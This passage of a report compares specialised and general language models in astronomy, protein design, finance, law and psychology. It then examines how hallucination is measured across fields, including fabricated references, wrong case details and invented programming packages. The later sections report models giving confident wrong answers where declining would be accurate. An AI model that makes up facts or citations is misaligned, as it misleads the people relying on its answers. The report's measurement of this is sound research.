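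Lama and colleagues examined a sample of answers and found that some models started from the right physical relation but never finished the derivation, while others made errors with units or constants. All the models they compared across problem lengths did worse on longer problems, where one early mistake can make the later steps wrong.

Research papers are also a poor place to learn such skills, since they usually report results and skip routine steps. Developers of recent general models have instead used large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AstroSage 70B learned from examples of worked reasoning, but without this kind of reinforcement learning. Lama and colleagues propose adapting a newer general model that already reasons well, to see whether astronomy training improves its score.

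Lucky guesses also raise scores on the multiple-choice test but barely affect Olympiad scores. An 8-billion-parameter model that scores 82% on the multiple-choice test may therefore be a decent quick reference for standard facts but almost useless for calculations.

Neither test covers everyday research, such as finding a flaw in an analysis or writing code to process telescope data, so the scores in both columns of the table are weak evidence of how well a model would help an astronomer with such work.

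### Chemistry and the design of proteins

The evidence from chemistry text is weaker than that from astronomy. In the DatologyAI experiments described earlier, early exposure to specialist text helped least in chemistry. The small gain there was in predicting chemical text, which may not help a model plan a synthesis.

Much of the specialised AI in chemistry and biology learns from data other than prose. RFdiffusion, for example, learned to generate three-dimensional protein shapes from known protein structures. Unlike specialised language models such as AstroSage, these models cannot discuss a paper, but general language models have begun to compete with them.

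OpenAI itself used to take a specialised approach. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes the company's GPT-4b micro, a model trained on protein data enriched with information about evolution and function. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, in which general GPT-6 models design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

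In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, a common first step towards a drug. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another.

GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, but specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that fold into those shapes. Specialised models also helped choose which candidates to make. These screening models included Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of a general model working with specialised ones.

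In the second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote sequences itself. It redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound it. It also redesigned parts of five antibodies used as treatments, and 179 of the 272 new versions (66%) still bound their targets. These rates are much higher partly because the model started from proteins that already worked.

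Comparisons with specialised models give mixed results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19% success rate, well above 10.9%, although a fair comparison would need the same targets and laboratory methods. On MotifBench, a computer test of building a protein around a required fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

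General models did best on a task closer to chemistry. GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how a small molecule fits against a protein about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L.

In its account of GPT-4b micro, OpenAI warned that computer tests are often of limited value for protein models, because a better score may not carry over to the laboratory. About the GPT-6 results, it added that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks and remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. A protein that attaches to its target must still pass tests of stability, biological effect and safety before it can become a medicine.

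The GPT-6 results show that a general model can now do work that recently required a specialised one. They also suggest a division of labour in which the general model proposes designs and specialised models check them.

### How long does a cost advantage last?

A specialised model can still be worth building if it does the same job for less money. *AstroMLab 4* estimates that running the archive's whole astrophysics section through AstroSage 70B would cost about $1,000, compared with $10,000 for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 1.3 points higher. The three flagship models that AstroSage 70B matched cost 35 to 75 times as much to run.

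These figures exclude the cost of training. Continued pretraining and fine-tuning together took about 211,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $422,000 at $2 an hour. If processing the archive once saves $9,000, it would have to be processed about 47 times to recover that cost. AstroSage 8B took only about 28,600 GPU-hours to train, or $57,000, so a small model could recover its cost much sooner if it is good enough for the task.

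General models are also getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. For the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that this price has been falling about 13-fold a year. If it falls by a factor f each year, a specialised model that is r times cheaper loses its advantage after

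t = ln r ÷ ln f years.

With r = 10 and f = 13, that takes about 11 months. The 35- to 75-fold advantage over the flagships would last 17 to 20 months.

The decline slows over time, however. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a tenfold advantage lasts about 18 months. They caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and none of their five tests is about astronomy. But *AstroMLab 4* found an even faster trend on its own astronomy questions, with cost-efficiency improving about tenfold every six months.

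A specialised model also gets cheaper as hardware prices fall, but it does not benefit from better general models unless its developers adapt a new one. Cost is therefore a much stronger argument for specialisation when a large job needs doing now than when a model will take a year to build and then be used for several years.

The AstroSage researchers also favour their model because an observatory can run it on its own computers and keep unpublished data private. An open model also stays the same over time, which makes results easier to reproduce. Both benefits come from having the weights, though, and GPT-OSS 120B offers them without specialised astronomy training. An observatory that needs a private model for calculations would do better to start with GPT-OSS 120B. One that mainly needs recall would have to decide whether 3.3 more points on a multiple-choice test justify the extra training.

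## What has specialisation achieved in law, finance and the social sciences?

The first large finance model beat the general models of its day, but lost most of that lead to GPT-4 within months. Later finance models usually improve on the models they were built from, though the gains vary a lot from test to test. Legal models show a similar pattern, and their gains depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. In psychology, researchers have specialised a model to predict what people will do in an experiment.

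### BloombergGPT and the arrival of GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Just over 1% of the financial text was Bloomberg's own news and analysis, while about 82% came from websites that carry financial information and 4% from company filings.

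Wu and colleagues compared the model with three general models, the largest of which had 176 billion parameters. Two of the five public tests concern sentiment, which has a special meaning in finance. News that a company will cut 10,000 jobs sounds bad, but investors may welcome it. The other three involve sorting headlines about gold, finding the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements, and answering a series of questions about a company's earnings report.

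Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, soon tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of task. The table combines the two sets of results. The last column gives results for small models trained for the particular task.

| Task | Best earlier general model | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 50.3 | 51.1 | 86 | 84 |
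| Sentiment towards a named target | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Gold headlines | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions on earnings reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT outscored the earlier general models on four of the five tasks. GPT-4 then overtook it on the same four, by 33 points on the earnings questions, which require several steps of arithmetic. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from its own paper and did not always use the same test questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

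Bloomberg's internal tests showed a much larger advantage. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 across five sentiment tests, while the best general model averaged 35.8. These tests were closer to the company's real work, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen the test texts in training, without the labels.

As with Med-PaLM 2, we cannot tell from GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT whether the specialist text helped, because the two models differed in almost everything else. BloombergGPT has no base model, so a fair comparison would require a second 50-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of general text, which would have doubled an already large training cost.

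The small models in the last column scored best on two tasks. The best at finding names was a simple statistical model trained on similar agreements. For a narrow, repetitive task with plenty of labelled examples, training on the task itself worked better than training on financial text or using a much larger general model.

### Finance models tested against their base models

Most later developers have started from an existing model, so the specialised version can be compared fairly with its base. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, fine-tuned five general chat models on about two million samples, 54% of them financial. They report a "consistent improvement" on finance tasks, but their English results for the three larger models are uneven. The specialised Qwen 3 32B beat its base model on 11 of 13 tests. The specialised Llama 3.1 70B did better than its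 base on seven and worse on six, while the specialised Gemma 3 12B did better on five, worse on four and the same on four.

Every model improved at expanding financial acronyms, a test of simple recall. The smallest Llama model's score rose from 38% to 48% in English and from 17% to 28% in French. As with German medicine, the relative gain was larger in the language in which the base model was probably weaker.

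Specialisation also lowered the Qwen model's score on a programming test from 88% to 50%, though the Llama 70B model's score rose slightly. A bank that wanted one model for both reports and code would have to check for such a drop before switching to a specialised model.

Two models can also improve by very different amounts when given the same training data. In *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) continued the pretraining of two models on Japanese financial text, then fine-tuned both on 9.5 billion tokens of machine-written exercises with worked reasoning. On a set of Japanese finance tests, Qwen3-14B improved from 71.0 to 71.8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 66.9 to 72.5.

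The baselines were the official versions that a user would otherwise download, which makes the larger gain more convincing. Both models improved most on questions for financial planners, by about 7 and 13 points. On questions for accountants, gpt-oss-20b gained 7 points and Qwen lost almost 1. With fine-tuning alone, Qwen scored slightly below its official version, partly because it repeated itself or ignored the required answer format.

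Baidu's *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) reports larger gains from continued pretraining. Its 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 74.5 to 80.4 on a Chinese test of financial knowledge, and from 73.3 to 88.5 on a broader set of finance tasks. The second stage of this training included extra questions and answers, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format.

Reinforcement learning then greatly improved the model's financial calculations, which, like drug doses, have answers that a program can check. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 62.2 on a test of financial reasoning. Adding two stages of reinforcement learning, one for reasoning and one for using tools, raised this to 82.6, and letting the model run code raised it to 88.0.

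Improving one of a model's skills may weaken another. *QuantEval* (2026) reports that further training of the finance model DianJin-R1-7B, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, improved its quantitative reasoning but somewhat weakened its factual recall.

A developer also cannot judge a model's financial knowledge from its training loss. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) continued the pretraining of two small Llama models on 400 million tokens of US company filings. The loss on unseen filings fell mostly within the first 200 million tokens, and the loss on general text barely changed. Ponnock concludes that financial language is highly regular. Filings repeat the same legal phrases year after year, so a model may learn the phrasing well before the facts, as the German medical models seem to have done.

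### How do finance models compare with frontier models?

*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) tested three small finance models alongside general models of several sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three public tests, all of which ask questions about a supplied financial report.

| Model | Type | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
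| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 82.7 | 90.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 80.3 | 89.3 | 94.2 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance | 77.4 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Fin-o1-8B | Finance | 75.9 | 84.5 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 75.7 | 84.3 | 92.2 |
| Fino1-8B | Finance | 71.3 | 80.2 | 85.1 |

The best finance model trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3 to 5 points on each test. Fin-o1-8B and the general model Qwen3-8B, which are the same size, differ by less than half a point on every test. On ConvFinQA, the test of earnings questions, BloombergGPT scored 43% and GPT-4 scored 76%. A general model with 8 billion parameters now scores 84%, although the marking has changed since 2023.

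These tests mainly measure reading and arithmetic, because the facts are in the report. Professional exams require more knowledge of local rules. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tests general models on 321 questions from six Japanese accounting, tax, banking and financial planning exams. All the exams took place after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers.

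Without any tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. Both did worst on the tax accountants' exam, scoring 79% and 74% respectively. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4%, and several others scored below 65%. Most errors came from missing knowledge, and calculation errors were rare.

These results weaken the case for specialising a model in Japanese finance, at least for an organisation that can use a frontier model. Claude Fable 5 answered every question correctly on the highest-level exam for financial planners, while the adapted models of Okochi and colleagues scored 60% and 63% on planners' questions from an older test. The two tests are not directly comparable, but differences between the questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

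A specialised tool did better in *FORCE-Bench* (2026), where an agent built for company finance work scored 0.77 for accuracy, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.7. Both general models ran at their low reasoning setting, which may have held them back. As with OpenEvidence, the comparison tests a whole product, not specialist training of the weights.

### Legal models and the problem of marking a legal draft

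The largest openly released legal models include SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B, which Colombo and colleagues introduced in 2024. They further pretrained two general Mixtral models on about 540 billion tokens of legal text, then trained them to follow legal instructions. The resulting models outscored the original Mixtral models on LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks such as identifying what a contract clause does. These tasks do not cover the longer work that takes up much of a lawyer's time, such as drafting a complaint.

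*LegalMidm* selected six tasks to reflect what lawyers use AI for, based on the services of 20 legal technology companies in South Korea and the United States and consultation with two practising attorneys. The tasks are summarising judgments, answering questions with and without a document, drafting complaints, drafting petitions and answering multiple-choice questions. Law graduates, people working in the legal industry and attorneys then helped to write examples of each.

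The team added machine-written questions about Korean statutes. To guard against invention, they had GPT-4o copy out the provision that supported each answer, and a program discarded the example if the copied words did not appear in the statute. About two-thirds of the text for continued pretraining was general Korean web text. Training on this mix gave better results on most of the legal tasks than legal text alone.

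The resulting model has about 11 billion parameters. The team compared it with four general models of 27 to 70 billion parameters on 100 unseen examples of each task. It answered 65% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best general model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 45% correctly. The 20-point gap is probably too large to be luck, even with only 100 questions.

The written tasks are harder to interpret. The team marked them with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. If P is that length as a share of the answer and R is its share of the reference, the score is

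ROUGE-L = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

If the reference is "The defendant shall pay the plaintiff 10 million won", a draft that changes only "10" to "100" shares eight of nine words and scores 89%, even though it multiplies the debt by ten. "The plaintiff is owed 10 million won by the defendant" gives the right sum but scores only 53%.

LegalMidm averaged 41.1 on this measure, compared with 30.6 for the next best model, Qwen2.5-32B. When GPT-4o judged the same answers, the averages were nearly equal, at 7.87 and 7.80. The most likely explanation is that LegalMidm had learned the wording its human writers used, which the general models had never seen. Matching that wording is useful because a court may expect a complaint to follow a set form, but it is weak evidence of better legal judgment.

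LegalMidm's improvement over its starting model is clearer. In a separate experiment, legal training raised the model's average ROUGE-L score from 23.4 to 37.3 and the score GPT-4o gave its answers from 7.0 to 7.7. The training improved a small Korean model enough to match larger general ones on these tasks, but the team did not compare it with a frontier model.

### Does specialised text help larger models more?

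Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, ran a more controlled experiment. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web text, some on a general selection and others only on the legal, medical or accounting pages. Because all the models had extra training in Portuguese, better Portuguese alone could not explain an advantage for the specialised ones.

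The specialised models outperformed the general ones at every size. They also needed less computing to match the general models, and this saving grew with model size. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that larger models gain less from specialisation because they already know more, since the experiment compared two ways of using a training budget. A large model may use specialist text more efficiently even if it has less left to learn.

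The researchers scored the models by their perplexity on multiple-choice exam questions. Perplexity is another way to express the training loss. For n tokens with a total penalty L, it is

perplexity = e^(L ÷ n),

and lower is better. If the correct answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2, its perplexity is 5. Raising the probability to 0.3 reduces the perplexity to 3.3.

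Perplexity can detect small improvements that a count of correct answers would miss, but the model may not answer any more questions correctly. If the correct option becomes more probable but a wrong option also rises from 0.35 to 0.4 and remains the most probable, the model will still choose the wrong one. Perplexity can also fall because the model has learned how Brazilian exam questions are worded. The results are therefore good evidence that specialist text improves prediction of such exams, but weaker evidence that a lawyer or accountant would get better answers.

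### Training a model on one company's operations

A company's own procedures are a stronger test of the case for specialisation, because a general model has seen much less text about them. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) studied technical support for JP1, Hitachi's software for scheduling and managing computer jobs. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 18 million tokens of manuals and related documents, mixed with general Japanese text. They then fine-tuned it on about 12,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from the manuals.

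The test used ten real questions from customers, all too difficult for the ordinary service desk. The researchers divided the work of answering into three steps:

1. Recall the relevant facts about the product.
2. Reason from those facts to a conclusion.
3. Compose a full answer for the customer.

To find out which step was failing, the researchers gave the model the ideal result of a step and measured how much its final answers improved. The real questions are confidential, but the researchers made up a similar one about counting the jobs that had finished normally the day before. For this question, they could give the model the manual's descriptions of the relevant command and counters, so it didn't have to recall them. Or they could give it the conclusion that running the command would show the totals, which also removed most of the reasoning.

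Training solved the recall problem, since the specialised model did as well without the relevant passages as the original model did with them. But it still gave a satisfactory answer only 39% of the time. Supplying the conclusions improved its answers a great deal, so reasoning was still a weakness. Even then, some answers fell short because the model composed them badly. GPT-4o succeeded more than 90% of the time when given the conclusions, which suggests that a stronger general model could handle the writing.

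Experts on the product also rated answers to 20 questions, including the original ten. They found 10 of the specialised model's answers useful, compared with 7 from the original model, 7 from the original model with retrieval and 8 from GPT-4o. None was good enough to send without changes. With so few questions, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

The training data partly explain this pattern, because the manuals state what each command does but seldom show how an experienced engineer gets from a customer's complaint to the right command. Worked cases from engineers might fill this gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is also not a reasoning model, so a newer base model might do much better.

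### Predicting what people will choose

In psychology, a useful model may need to reproduce people's mistakes. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a model built to predict what participants do in experiments. Its training data are the records of 160 psychology experiments, written out as text and covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. In one common task, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this text with a LoRA adapter, applying the training loss only to the words that recorded each person's choice.

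The researchers tested Centaur on people whose records it had not seen. The average penalty, −log p, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for traditional cognitive models, which psychologists design by hand for particular kinds of experiment. The typical probability given to a person's actual choice was therefore about 64% for Centaur, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also beat the original Llama when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

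This is a clear gain over the base model, and it comes from a kind of data that general models are rarely trained on in such quantity. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified model of human cognition, but Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that it can predict choices without working at all like a human mind. They found that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven.

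Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was following the task instructions. They replaced the instructions with an order to choose a particular option. A participant who understood the order would obey it, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may rely partly on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat an option that has just paid out.

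A researcher could still try out an experiment on Centaur before recruiting people, provided the experiment resembles those in its training data. To use Centaur to explain people's choices, the researcher would need evidence that it reaches its predictions by a process similar to the one people use to choose.

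## Do models hallucinate more on niche technical questions?

Models tend to hallucinate more about obscure topics than well-known ones, but a question can be technical without being obscure. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons within a single field, such as between famous and obscure court cases. Comparisons between fields are harder to interpret, partly because researchers count hallucinations in different ways.

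### What does a hallucination rate measure?

Most of the specialist tests described so far count only correct answers, so a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that makes up an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to distinguish the two. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. Models answer closed-book and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

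One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

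Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest of these questions are ones it declined to answer or got only partly right. The index covers every question, and each wrong answer cancels a right one.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 of every 100 questions right and about 31 wrong. Its index was about 36 − 31 = 5, and its hallucination rate was about 48%, or 31 of the 64 questions it didn't get right. GPT-5 got 39 right but about 49 wrong, so its index was about −10 and its hallucination rate was 81%.

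Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results are not directly comparable with those from 2025. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best index score.

The table shows results per 100 questions. Several of the figures are worked out from the published scores, so they are approximate.

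| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | −6 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39 | 49 | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave fewer wrong answers, even though its questions were harder. The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Claude Fable 5.1 had fewer of these. A model that got 98 of 100 questions right and the other two wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

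The measures are connected by a simple identity:

wrong answers ÷ all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

For Claude 4.1 Opus, that is 64% × 48%, or about 31%. A model can therefore give more wrong answers on a niche subject either because it knows less about it or because it guesses more often when it doesn't know. The experiments by Kandpal and Mallen showed that accuracy falls on rare facts, but this doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because a model could decline to answer more often instead.

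*AA-Omniscience* cannot show whether models hallucinate more on obscure questions, because it has no easy ones for comparison. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies and kept a set that was hard in every field. They found that models from three different companies led in the six fields, so overall scores are a poor guide for a lawyer or programmer choosing a model.

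### Comparing one field with another

References make a convenient test of invention, because a paper either exists or it doesn't. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about 25 topics in each of four fields and looked up 69,557 of the resulting references in three databases. The measure was

hallucination rate = references that failed the check ÷ all references.

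The rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that models were trained on less structural engineering research because it appears mainly in subscription journals, while AI researchers post much of their work online for free. This is plausible, but Naser inferred rather than measured how much of each field's research the models were trained on.

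The references that passed the check also suggest that familiarity matters, because the models were mostly recalling famous papers. The median number of citations for these references was between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100.

A reference that failed the check was not necessarily invented. Naser's program scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Another model searched the web for 75 references in that range and found that 71 were real. Only 6% of the failures did not resemble any indexed paper.

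If the 65–79 group counts as real, the overall rate falls from about 42% to 17%. The results therefore don't establish that half of the structural engineering papers were made up. Some of the gap between fields could also come from the matching, if engineering titles are harder to match for reasons unrelated to the model.

The choice of model mattered more than the field. GPT-5-mini's rate was 11.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 56.8%. Naser tested only small and mid-sized models, and the gap between fields may be narrower for the largest ones. In the reference experiment by Smith and colleagues described earlier, the largest model did well on nearly every topic, regardless of how much literature there was.

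Naser also found that all ten models hallucinated more when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, with overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both rates are higher than those for the four fields, probably because the field totals include prompts that gave the model a list of real papers to choose from. Foundational papers are mentioned in many other documents, so the gap between recent and foundational papers fits the idea that repetition helps. But some recent papers may have come out after a model's training ended, so the model would never have seen them.

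### HalluHard and the trouble with technical detail

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *HALLUHARD*. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim.

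A judging system then extracted individual claims, found the cited sources, read their full text where it could and checked each claim against them. It agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The measure for law, research and medicine was

hallucination rate = claims that failed the check ÷ claims checked.

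Programmers rarely cite sources, so Fan and colleagues checked code for packages and functions that do not exist, or commands that could not work as written. One mistake was enough to fail the whole answer:

hallucination rate = answers with at least one such mistake ÷ all answers.

The table shows the rates without web search, in percent. Search roughly halved the average rate of Claude Opus 4.5.

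| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |

The programming column counts whole answers and the other three count claims, so only those three can be compared with one another. Every model did much better on law than on research or medicine.

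In these figures, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist, if any detail of the citation was wrong, or if the source supported only part of the claim. On the research questions, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference, and 83.9% were not fully supported by the source it named. This does not mean that 83.9% of the claims were false, because a true statement attached to the wrong paper also counted as a hallucination.

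Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears all over the web, while its detailed findings appear mainly in the paper itself. If so, a famous paper can contain rare facts, and a model may be able to name the paper but not report what its third table shows. The same would apply to a well-known medical guideline with 80 pages of recommendations.

This could also explain the lower rates in law. Many of the legal questions came from bar exams or asked about general rules, such as whether a court may admit a witness's testimony. Many textbooks and websites repeat such rules. Questions about a clinic's local court, or about one clause of a little-used regulation, might have given a very different result. The gap between law and medicine in the table may therefore have more to do with the questions than with the fields.

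### Famous and forgotten cases in one field

Comparing common and rare topics within one field removes much of this difficulty. Fan and colleagues' programming questions allow this because they cover four languages. Python is by far the most widely used, R is common in statistics, and Scala and Elixir have smaller communities. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one mistake, again without search.

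| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 85.3 |

Almost every model had its lowest hallucination rate in Python. The gap was large for GPT-5 but small for GPT-5.2 with thinking and for Claude Opus 4.5. Each language had only about 150 answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

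Some of the gap may come from how much software exists for each language, as well as how much the model has read about it. For example, one question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular networking job. Python may well have five libraries for a given job when a smaller language has two, and a model that tries to complete the list will then have to invent the other three.

Court cases offer a cleaner comparison. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models the same kinds of question about each case, such as who wrote the majority opinion or which earlier case it cited. For questions with a recorded answer, they calculated

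hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions.

The share of wrong answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Admissions of ignorance did not count as wrong but stayed in the total. These figures are from the "Wrong" column of the *AA-Omniscience* table and are not what Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

No database records the central holding of every case, so for questions like that Dahl and colleagues asked the model twice, with some randomness in its answers. If the two answers contradicted each other, at least one had to be wrong. This gives a minimum, because a model can also repeat the same mistake:

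hallucination rate ≥ contradictory pairs ÷ all pairs.

The models date from 2023, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern across courts is more useful. All four models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, where most lawsuits begin.

Part of that difference comes from how easy the answer is to guess. A case's citation reveals the level of the court that decided it. If that is the Supreme Court, a model asked to name the court can work out the answer, because there is only one. For lower-court cases, it has to choose among 13 federal appeals courts or 94 district courts.

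Comparing cases within the Supreme Court avoids this problem, because the court, the legal system and the questions stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked the court's cases by how central they were in the network of citations between cases, and found that models hallucinated less often on more prominent ones. For three of the four models, the rate dropped sharply among the most prominent tenth. The models also did best on cases from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest. These results are strong evidence that familiarity matters separately from the field.

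The models did worse on cases from the appeals court for the District of Columbia than on those from any other appeals court, even though lawyers generally regard it as the most influential. A court's standing among lawyers may be a poor guide to how often its individual decisions appear in training text.

Naser describes a similar comparison in mental health. In an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. These conditions all fall within mental health, so a difference between fields is unlikely to explain the gap.

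### Why rare diseases are weaker evidence

Rare diseases seem like an obvious test of niche knowledge. The 60% failure rate mentioned earlier, which Badhe and colleagues cite, comes from *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *MIMIC-RD* extracted symptoms and other findings from the hospital records of 145 patients with rare diseases, then asked five open models to list the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the 60% failure rate and ranked the right disease first only 20% of the time.

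That is poor performance, but it is not a hallucination rate, because all ten suggestions may be real diseases that fit some of the symptoms, and the model had no option to decline. The study also had no comparison group of common diseases, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from rarity.

The records themselves were hard to interpret. Each patient had 128 findings on average, many times more than in earlier tests built from tidy case reports. The models did better when a patient's findings closely matched the published description of the disease. A doctor's summary that picked out the ten relevant findings might therefore have helped a lot, even though the disease was just as rare.

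### Real but obscure, or entirely made up?

Questions about things that do not exist, like the Storyhouse bookstore, test whether a model declines when it should. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 such concepts by recombining parts of real names, and kept only those that never appear in the 2.3 trillion tokens of the Dolma corpus. Examples include "pericline circuit" and "Battle for Wagner". Their measure is

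hallucination rate = questions the model did not decline ÷ all questions.

Six widely used small models had hallucination rates from 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73.3% (Gemma 3 12B). The average rate roughly doubled, from 16.2% when models were asked whether the concept existed to 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. A professional who comes across an unfamiliar term is more likely to ask what it means, which assumes that the term is real.

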